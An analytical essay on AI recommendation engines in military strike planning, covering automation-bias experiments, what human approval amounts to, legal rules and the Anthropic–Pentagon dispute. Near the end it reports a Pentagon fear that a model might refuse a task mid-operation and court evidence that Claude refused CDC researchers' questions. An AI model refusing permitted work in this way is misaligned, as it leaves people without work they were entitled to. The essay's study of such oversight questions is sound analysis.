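Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of current AI, argued after the Minab strike that nobody will know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military studies collateral damage empirically. He adds in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that the answer may differ by task, and that AI may help in logistics and planning but make more errors in targeting. The records needed for such studies are becoming harder to get. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty assessments with reporters in spring 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald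 Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026).

### What a sound test would measure

A good test would start by separating several qualities that the word "viable" runs together:

| Quality | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Workable | The share of top-ranked plans that crews could actually fly, with the weather, fuel and weapons of that day |
| Close to the best | The plan's expected value as a share of the best known plan's; in the two-weapon example, the greedy plan scores 9.4 out of 12.6, or 75 per cent |
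| Honest about its chances | Whether attacks given a 70 per cent chance of success succeed about 70 per cent of the time |
| Safe | The number of plans that hit a protected site or exceed a limit on civilian harm, reported separately from minor faults |
| Steady | How much the plan changes when someone shuffles the target list or alters an unimportant figure |
| Fast | The time from receiving the problem to approving a plan, including data preparation and checking |

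The safety count needs its own row because an average may not show how serious the worst errors are. If 97 per cent of a tool's plans are viable, the other 3 per cent might only waste fuel, or they might include a strike on a clinic. Testers could plant known errors in the data, such as a school recorded as a barracks or an out-of-stock weapon listed as available, and count the errors caught by the software, the errors caught by people, and the errors missed by both.

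Testers should give the same problems to experienced crews without the AI, crews with it, the AI alone, and a conventional solver of the kind used for weapon assignment for decades. The comparison with the solver is needed to tell whether the AI adds anything. Judges should score the plans without knowing where they came from, and the testers should publish the results for every tool, including those that did poorly. At least some of the problems should involve a full day of missions competing for the same tankers.

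Measuring the software's effect on civilians would take far more strikes than the Somalia investigation had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 1 strike in 7 harming civilians to 1 in 5, researchers would need roughly 680 strikes with the software and 680 without it. They would also need both sets of strikes to follow similar rules, and an independent count of the harm. A military could begin by logging, for every strike, the software's recommendations, which ones staff accepted or changed, and what investigators later found on the ground.

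## What human approval amounts to

A bad recommendation leads to a bad strike only if the people who approve it let it through. Their chance of stopping it depends first on what the software shows them. Suppose an engine has solved the earlier two-weapon problem, and an officer has 12 minutes to approve the result:

| On the screen | What the officer can check | What the officer can't see |
|---|---|---|
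| Proposed pairing: weapon 1 to B, weapon 2 to A | Whether each weapon suits its target | Pairings that the software ruled out beforehand |
| Alternative: both weapons to A | What that plan gives up (it destroys 9.4 points instead of 12.6) | Plans that the software didn't display |
| Reason: highest expected value | Whether that is what the commander wants | Who set the values and chances of success, and on what evidence |
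| Time left: 12 minutes | Whether there is time to call the squadron | Whether the enemy or the staff's own schedule sets the deadline |

An experienced officer can review the middle column quickly, but the right-hand column takes longer because someone has to trace each figure to its source.

Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes an early design for a real system of this kind, built around the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Each row of the display is a missile and each column a target, with a red column for a target that has just appeared. If a missile can reach the new target, the cell shows how long the controller has left to decide. An empty cell means the missile can't be redirected to that target. In one version, a circle beside each time shows how well the missile fits the target,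 from white for a poor fit to black for the best.

The circle combines the time to impact, the priorities of the missile's old and new targets, and how long the missile can loiter. A controller sees the combined result but not how much each factor counted or why a cell is empty. A fuller prototype that Cummings describes separately adds a map and a time bar showing each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel, so the controller can at least check the timing independently.

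Maven's public demonstrations don't establish what reasons an approving officer receives, or whether the officer can see the assets that the software excluded.

### Approving a target and approving an allocation

In the US cycle, approval of the target list settles whether to attack B, and later approval of the attack plan settles which aircraft and weapon to use and when. An officer who approves the attack plan will normally assume that B is a proper target, and the engine's recommendation rests on the same assumption.

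The two approvals still affect each other. In the earlier example, analysts expected weapon 2 to cause no civilian casualties at target A and weapon 1 to cause one. If weapon 2 is out of stock and the engine substitutes weapon 1, the plan still attacks an approved target, but nobody considered the expected casualty when approving it. A safe system would send the target back for a new decision whenever a change of weapon, hour or direction of attack raises the expected harm.

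Official assurances usually concern the target. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. He didn't mention the choice of aircraft or weapon, so a commander could keep that promise and still accept every aircraft and weapon the software proposes.

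### What the pace of strikes can show

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds per target. Twenty reviewers splitting the targets would have had about 29 minutes per target, or 14 if they worked in two shifts of ten.

| Targets | One reviewer | Twenty at once, without a break | Two shifts of ten |
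|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

The middle row uses a figure from a sworn declaration by Stanley, which Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic. The last row uses 5,000 targets a day, the number Maven can process with language models, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone approved 5,000 strikes in a day.

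All these figures assume that the review started when the attacks did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that staffs identify and plan many deliberate targets long in advance. If twenty people had reviewed 1,000 targets for eight hours a day over the 30 days before the war, they would have had 4.8 person-hours for each.

A staff can study a target for months before an attack, but it learns which aircraft and tankers are available only shortly beforehand. On the opening day, the staff may therefore have spent hours reviewing the targets but only minutes reviewing the aircraft and weapons assigned to them.

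The time per target also differs between levels of command. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets in a two-hour meeting spends an average of seven seconds on each. If the staff has already resolved all but 30, the commander can spend four minutes on each of those and none on the rest. The average is still seven seconds, so it doesn't show whether the staff did that work.

Tempo alone can't prove that officers rubber-stamped the strikes or that they reviewed them carefully. An officer who has 29 minutes can still approve a strike after two seconds. At Minab, several earlier reviews had missed the error. To judge how good a review was, an investigator would need to know how long each officer had the package open, what they looked up, and how many faults they caught.

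### "Accept, accept, accept"

In the best-known account of how approval can become automatic, Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Manson argues that the process is now so fast that people are losing the ability to verify its results.

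This is one man's experience, and it concerns potential targets, not the choice of aircraft or weapons. Accepting a detection may only have moved it to the next stage, where others could still reject it. But those reviewers may assume that he looked closely, and if three people in a row each rely on the others, the target passes three checks without anyone examining it.

Schuyler Moore of Central Command said in 2024 that people constantly check the recommendations and that errors tend to be obvious. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she said, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*. The command had far fewer targets to handle then, two years before the war with Iran.

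Her description and Manson's can both be accurate. Moore's rule requires a human to check in at the end of a step, and the targeter who clicked "accept" did so. Manson's account is about how closely that person looks.

Staffs without AI didn't examine everything either. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff left much of the information it collected unused because it had too few analysts. Software that shows reviewers the right report could improve their checks, provided they read it.

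### Experiments with advice on allocation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Two experiments tested this bias, or something close to it, on the task of assigning missiles to targets.

In the first, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia a printed version of the Tomahawk display. The students had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz. Each then chose a missile for a new target twice, once with the circles that ranked three candidates and once without. Half the students received intelligence in their briefing that the algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

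Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was right. Overall, the ranking had no significant effect on how often they chose correctly, but students given a wrong ranking did significantly worse than those given a right one (p = 0.024, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 if the ranking made no difference).

The result is consistent with automation bias but doesn't rule out other causes. Students given the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain write that the test doesn't establish cause and effect.

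The second experiment is closer to daily strike planning. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave participants, mostly MIT students, five minutes to match a set of missiles to a larger set of missions. Participants could do this by hand or use an automatic planner, which respected all the firm limits but usually didn't find the best plan. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the mission priorities after three and a half minutes.

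The analysis covered 16 people. Time pressure doubled the odds that they would use the planning software, although with so few people the true increase could be anywhere from 16 per cent to more than threefold. Their scores didn't change significantly, which may mean the software made up for the lost time or the pressure was too mild to affect them.

The participants' behaviour is more informative than the averages. Some refused to use an algorithm they didn't know and had heard was imperfect, and the new orders seemed to cause them the most difficulty. The participant with the best score under time pressure considered the algorithm good enough, let it make a plan, and then improved the plan by reassigning a pair of missiles. A person can therefore rely on the software and still check its work, at least when the plan is small enough to read.

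Neither experiment used a staff of trained strike planners or involved aircraft, tankers or civilians. They are still the closest evidence here on how people treat advice about allocation.

### Experiments with advice on identification

In the larger and newer experiments, people instead had to identify what they were looking at. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

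People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures measure willingness to follow AI rather than error, because some of the advice was right.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied a decision with higher stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, they reminded 135 people that errors could kill children, then briefly showed them eight images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants had to remember how one of the images had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

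When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. It would have fallen to about 46 per cent if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, but they kept some judgement and were more likely to reverse wrong ones. People who considered the robot more intelligent followed it more.

Participants had to rely on a fleeting memory and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend to model real military targeting. A strike planner can usually go back to the image or call someone, but a planner with only a few seconds for each target would be more like these participants.

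In the newest study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft during practice. The public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap in rates remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain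 all of it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the bigger problem. That figure is probably too high. The paper describes analysing only trials in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer, but it counts 516 trials, nearly as many as there would be with no such limit. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four-ninths of those rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 524 trials. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include many cases in which a participant was already right, the AI gave the same answer and the participant kept it.

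Distrusting a system when it is correct can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite error in 2003, when faults in the Patriot air-defence system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

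The cadet study tested only whether people follow a wrong recommendation. People can also fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Officials described this kind of failure in their account of Minab, saying that some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, people who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. But few people would describe their own decision that way, so how they act on wrong advice is better evidence than how they explain it. Holbrook's participants also had the final say when they reversed their answers.

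### Remedies and their evidence

Showing several options doesn't ensure that people compare them. The Tomahawk display offered three candidates, and students still did worse when the ranking was wrong. Cummings and Guerlain therefore kept the software that filters out unusable missiles but removed the ranking from their next prototype. They also cite an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than those given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. The experimenters concluded that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the situation and not recommend an action.

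A planner can't work through hundreds of targets without recommendations, but the software could present options that differ in purpose. In the tanker example, that means showing the plan for A alone next to the plan for B and C, without ranking them. Ten versions of the second plan with different take-off times would offer no real choice. The experiments above didn't test this kind of display.

The software can also display its assumptions, for example that the sky over A will be clear or that a squadron hasn't confirmed its pilots' qualifications. The evidence that this helps is indirect. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group from the public hardly reacted. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make people verify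 the output independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A button that opens the latest image of the target may therefore be more useful than a paragraph explaining the recommendation.

Requiring people to make their own plan first may not stop them from deferring to the recommendation. Participants in all the identification experiments gave their own answer before they heard the advice, and Holbrook's participants still abandoned theirs in most disagreements. The rule does leave a record of each disagreement, which a second person could examine.

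Planning every target by hand would also take a lot of time. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, people typically needed about 19 minutes to produce their options. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take about 317 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 26 people. A staff could instead plan one target in 20 by hand, which would take about 16 hours and show how often the software's plan differs from theirs.

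Seeding known errors can test reviewers during daily work as well as software in trials. A supervisor adds false packages to the queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. Twenty packages are too few to give much confidence, because reviewers who reject all 20 could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of similar errors. If they reject all of 100, that limit falls to about 3 per cent. The system must block every seeded package from reaching a crew, even if a reviewer approves it.

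Research on automation gives some support for seeding. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reports that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As an engine improves, reviewers see fewer faults and have less reason to look for them. Seeded errors would give them faults to find, although none of the experiments described here tested this with strike planners.

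Rejections are easy to log, but the rejection rate alone is a poor measure of how well an officer reviews strike packages. Suppose two officers each review the same 100 packages, five of which are bad, and each rejects five. One may have rejected the five bad packages, while the other rejected five good ones. The log can distinguish the two officers only if it also records the reason for each decision, the time spent on it and the later findings.

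The evidence for training is the most encouraging, but it is still weak. The cadets, who had military and AI training, made fewer errors than the public, but they also differed in other ways, and the researchers surveyed them three years later. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI followed it more than people with none, so short courses may make people more likely to follow it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that interface design contributes to the bias even in highly trained users such as pilots, so training can't make up for a poorly designed interface.

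Most of these remedies take up some of the time the software saves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that staffs could use the saved time to review plans and explore alternatives, or to respond faster. They also warn that leaders who see how quickly the software moves information may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still needs.

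## Where decision support becomes delegated targeting

Targeting is delegated when the software's output in effect determines what the force attacks and how, regardless of who formally approves it. Both hurried reviewers and the software's designers can cause this. The table shows five steps from support to delegation, using the three invented targets and a tanker that can supply 50 units of fuel.

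| Step | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Shows the four workable plans: A, B, C, or B and C together | Compares them and picks one |
| 2. Rank | Puts B and C together first (9.6 points) and A second (7.0) | Picks one, with a favourite already marked |
| 3. Preselect | Fills in the orders for B and C | Confirms them or asks for another plan |
| 4. Act unless vetoed | Sends the orders at 10:00 unless someone stops it | Stops the orders or lets them go |
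| 5. Act alone | Sends the orders | Learns about them afterwards |

If software acts on its plans unless an officer vetoes them, rather than only preselecting them for approval, strikes go ahead when nobody responds. An officer who has time to examine only 60 of 100 strike packages would let the other 40 go ahead unexamined, whereas they would wait if the software only preselected them. The same happens to any packages not yet examined if the officer falls ill or loses the connection.

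In public demonstrations of Maven, a user still chooses from the ranked assets and, according to CSIS, then orders the strike. There is no public evidence that US planning software sends aircraft to attack without human approval, whether or not a person can veto the attack.

These steps describe what the software may do, not how much the person decides. An officer with a full day to veto a plan may use more judgement than one with a minute to choose from a ranked list.

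### Delegation with the approval button still in place

A developer can decide the order of targets without anyone noticing. In the ranking example, weights of 2 and 1 put the rescored B first, while weights of 4 and 1 put A first, and both sets of weights fitted the commander's guidance. If the software came with weights of 2 and 1 and nobody changed them, the developer put B first. The approving officer sees a list presented as following the commander's priorities and has no reason to suspect that the developer decided the order.

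Software can also remove options before anyone sees them. In the earlier weapon-matching example, one plan destroyed 12.6 points of target value with three expected civilian casualties, another 9.4 with one, and a third 7 with none.

Suppose a designer hides any plan worth less than 70 per cent of the best one to keep the screen tidy. The cut-off is 8.8 points, so the officer sees the plans with three casualties and one casualty, but not the plan with none. The officer might have rejected that plan anyway because it destroys much less, but the designer has already excluded it, probably without thinking about civilians.

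The tanker example shows how a fuel limit can overturn a commander's priorities. An engine that maximises total value drops A, the commander's first target, because using the available fuel on B and C gains 2.6 more points. The officer who approves the attack plan sees two sound missions and may not notice that A is missing. The commander could keep control by setting terms in advance, such as allowing the engine to drop A only for a gain of at least 4 points. Since the gain here is only 2.6, A would stay in the plan, and the software would be applying the commander's decision.

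Commanders have always left many such choices to their staffs. Planners who brief three courses of action have usually discarded others, and few commanders ask to see them all. But a commander can ask a planner why an option is missing and hold the planner accountable for a bad choice. No one is accountable for a default setting in software unless someone has recorded who chose it, so delegation is most dangerous when the commander doesn't know it has happened.

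### Tests for telling support from delegation

| Question | Sign of support | Sign of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the weights? | The commander, or an officer the commander named | The developer, through a default |
| Can the approver see discarded options? | Yes, with the rule that removed each one | No, only the options that survived |
| How often do reviewers refuse a recommendation? | Often when it is bad, rarely when it is good | Rarely in either case |
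| Can an investigator reconstruct the choice? | Yes, from the saved data, weights and software version | No, or only from people's memories |

Each test has a weakness. A commander may sign the weights without reading them. Nobody can study hundreds of discarded options, so the software should group them by reason, such as "out of range", and show in full any that would cause less civilian harm. A low refusal rate may only mean that the engine is good, so a staff needs planted errors to check whether it would catch bad recommendations. A complete record helps investigators after a strike, but software can leave one even when it made the choice alone.

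A staff could test more directly whether the engine or the officer determines the outcome by rerunning 100 old planning problems, first changing only the engine's weights and then only the approving officer. If new weights change 60 of the approved plans and a new officer changes two, the weights mostly determine which plans are approved. Two officers might also agree because the engine is right, so some of the problems should contain a known fault.

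### Whether final approval is enough

US commanders say that humans always make the final decision. The best argument for their position is that a commander who approves a strike must answer for it, whatever the software proposed, and so has good reason to look closely. The software may also show the commander facts that would otherwise have stayed in a separate system. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, although it cites no test of either. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), Israel similarly says that a human operator must approve every lethal action, and it has played down its target-recommendation software as little more than an Excel sheet.

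Legal scholars such as Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo disagree, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They argue that software can shape a decision so much that the human no longer exercises judgement. By the time an officer sees a strike package, software may have selected the intelligence, removed most of the options and highlighted a preferred one. Each of these influences may be reasonable, but together they can leave the officer only one realistic choice. If the officer did not exercise judgement before a bad strike, punishing them afterwards does not remedy that.

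Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". RUSI warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions even under tight safeguards.

Wood and colleagues take a third position, that rules should address particular systems and uses instead of AI in general. Knowing the flaws of a facial-recognition program, for example, is little help in judging a program that translates intercepted speech. They still consider target recommenders more troubling than tools that only process intelligence, because people can hand the burden of deciding who might live or die to a recommender. They add that autonomous weapons may be less likely to cause this problem. If so, banning those weapons would do little to prevent it.

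Strike planning shows how specific such rules would have to be. Wood and colleagues discuss target recommenders under decision support and refuelling route planning under process optimisation. One engine can do both jobs, and in the tanker example a fuel limit changes which targets the force attacks. A rule for target recommenders that exempted logistics software would miss this effect.

US commanders and their critics agree that a person must decide, but they disagree over whether approving the software's plan proves that a person did. Records of real reviews would help to settle this. The commanders' case would be much stronger if experienced staffs caught most planted errors and often changed plans for reasons the software didn't have. If a staff's plans followed the default weights no matter who approved them, the critics would be right about that staff. The experiments on automation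 bias favour the critics, because people followed wrong advice even when they had the final say, but none tested a working strike staff.

Comparing how often reviewers miss errors in image recognition, target ranking and tanker planning would help assess Wood and colleagues' argument. If the rates differ greatly, each task needs its own rules, but if they are similar, one general rule for human review might be enough.

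### What the laws of armed conflict require

The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It disputes some of the protocol's details but accepts the core of the following three rules as customary law, which binds all states.

- **Distinction:** forces may attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
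- **Proportionality:** forces may not attack if they expect incidental civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions in attack:** planners must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

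Distinction depends mostly on the target list that the engine receives, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. Proportionality applies to each attack, and the engine affects it because the choice of weapon and hour changes the expected harm. The rule on precautions overlaps most with the engine's work because it covers the choice of means and methods of attack, which includes the aircraft, weapon and time.

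Article 57 of the protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers more people than the officer who gives final approval. A staff officer who sets a limit on civilian casualties or hides some of the plans is arguably helping to plan the attack. It is less clear whether the wording also covers a developer who chose a default setting years earlier.

If several targets would give a similar military advantage, the same article requires the attacker to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. An engine that settles ties by list order could break this rule without anyone noticing. The United States has disputed that this part of Article 57 is customary law.

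Better software may also make the duty of precaution stricter. The law requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances. A staff planning by hand could fairly say that it had no time to compare 50 versions of an attack. That defence would be harder to make if the staff's software compared them in seconds but didn't show the least harmful one. The law wouldn't necessarily oblige the commander to choose the plan with no expected casualties, because that plan destroys much less, but the commander needs to see it to weigh it against the others.

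### Whether planning software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention software, so lawyers have to decide whether a recommendation engine fits any of the three terms.

One argument against reviewing an engine as a means of warfare is that it harms nobody by itself and a person can ignore its output. Another is that if everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare, states would have to review maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. The argument for review is that a method of warfare is a way of using weapons, and an engine can directly shape how weapons are used by proposing which one to use, when and against what. The case for a review is strongest when staff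 routinely follow the engine and weakest when it only stores and displays data.

A review could check whether the engine hides less harmful plans, whether a high target value can outweigh a limit on casualties, and what happens when data is missing. It couldn't determine in advance whether each attack will be proportionate. The review could also go out of date when someone changes the weights or replaces a language model, so the state would have to decide which changes require another review.

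Article 36 doesn't bind the United States as a treaty rule, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons, so the Pentagon also has to decide whether planning software counts as a weapon.

### Directive 3000.09 and the AI strategy of January 2026

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out its three categories:

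- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon works in the same way, but an operator can monitor and halt it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Whatever the category, the directive requires a design that lets people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. They can exercise that judgment when deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon that then operates by itself, and they don't have to approve each shot.

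The directive doesn't clearly cover a recommendation engine in an air operations centre. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that prioritise targets an operator has selected, or that help time the shot, and an engine might do either. But the directive regulates weapon systems, and an engine that sends proposals to a planner isn't obviously part of one. Whether the directive applies may depend on how closely the engine connects to the missile or aircraft.

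The definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves out cases where software chooses the target but a person carries out the strike. For example, an engine might choose a target and send the order to a pilot without anyone reviewing it. The aircraft isn't an autonomous weapon, because the pilot still flies there and releases the bomb. If the engine sent the same order directly to an unmanned launcher that fired at once, the engine and launcher together would come much closer to meeting the definition.

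On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Its subsection on "responsible AI" rejected "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". The strategy also encourages the use of AI. RUSI reports that exercises without it may face a review by the department's cost directors. Under the clause, only the law and the Pentagon's own rules limit how the department uses a supplier's AI, so where those don't clearly cover planning software, the contract adds no further limit.

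### Congress and the UN weapons talks

By April 2026 Congress had imposed only reporting requirements in this area. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and report each year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Congressional Research Service found no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be.

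The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more in June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require:

- supervision by human operators, with ways to intervene, stop the system or take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- tests in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts
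- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- a ban on using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep lethal force under human authority.

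The duty to keep records would help investigators reconstruct a choice, but the Arms Control Association's summary mentions only the selection of targets. A record that explained why the software chose a target, but not why it assigned a particular weapon, would omit an important decision. The testing rule may also be hard to carry out, because the same year's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds.

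The House and Senate hadn't agreed on a final bill by mid-November. Such rules may soon have more political support, since Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Senator Jack Reed will chair the Senate committee from January, and the committee's draft largely follows a bill he introduced with Senator Chris Coons.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Before the November review conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to give themselves one year to negotiate binding rules. It defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets through sensor processing rather than human input, so the definition excludes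 a planning engine whose proposals a person approves.

The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave an expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement that kept a treaty possible. The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 countries had called for at the UN General Assembly a month earlier.

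### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the contract dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

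In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and told defence contractors to end all business with the company.

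The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their commanders must decide how to use force within the law, and that no supplier should be able to veto a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Waiting for an answer during an operation could cost lives. The Pentagon also feared that a model trained by a company with Anthropic's views might refuse a task mid-operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

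Anthropic argues that a developer knows its product's limits and should be free to refuse uses the product isn't ready for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law doesn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also showed that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see users' questions.

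The government applied the label under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who can be the source of a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
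| Result | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld by two judges to one |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court didn't dispute that the first law requires a hostile motive or that Anthropic had none. The court held that the second law doesn't require such a motive, while the dissenting judge thought it does.

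The two courts also interpreted some of the same events differently. The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The district court found that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found that an unnamed executive had raised a question about an operation, but that Amodei had confirmed before the label was applied that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

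The label under the second law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court hadn't ruled two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

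### What a supplier's ban means for a recommender

A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would rule out a system that chooses and attacks targets on its own. It would probably also rule out one that attacks unless someone vetoes it, although that depends on how the contract defines lethal autonomous warfare. It wouldn't prevent a language model from listing, ranking or preselecting options for a person to approve. The Pentagon could therefore have used Claude to draft courses of action for strikes while respecting both of Anthropic's restrictions.

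The ban also doesn't show that Anthropic considered Claude reliable enough to recommend strikes. A supplier may permit a use because it trusts the people who check the output, and that trust could be misplaced if they check very little.

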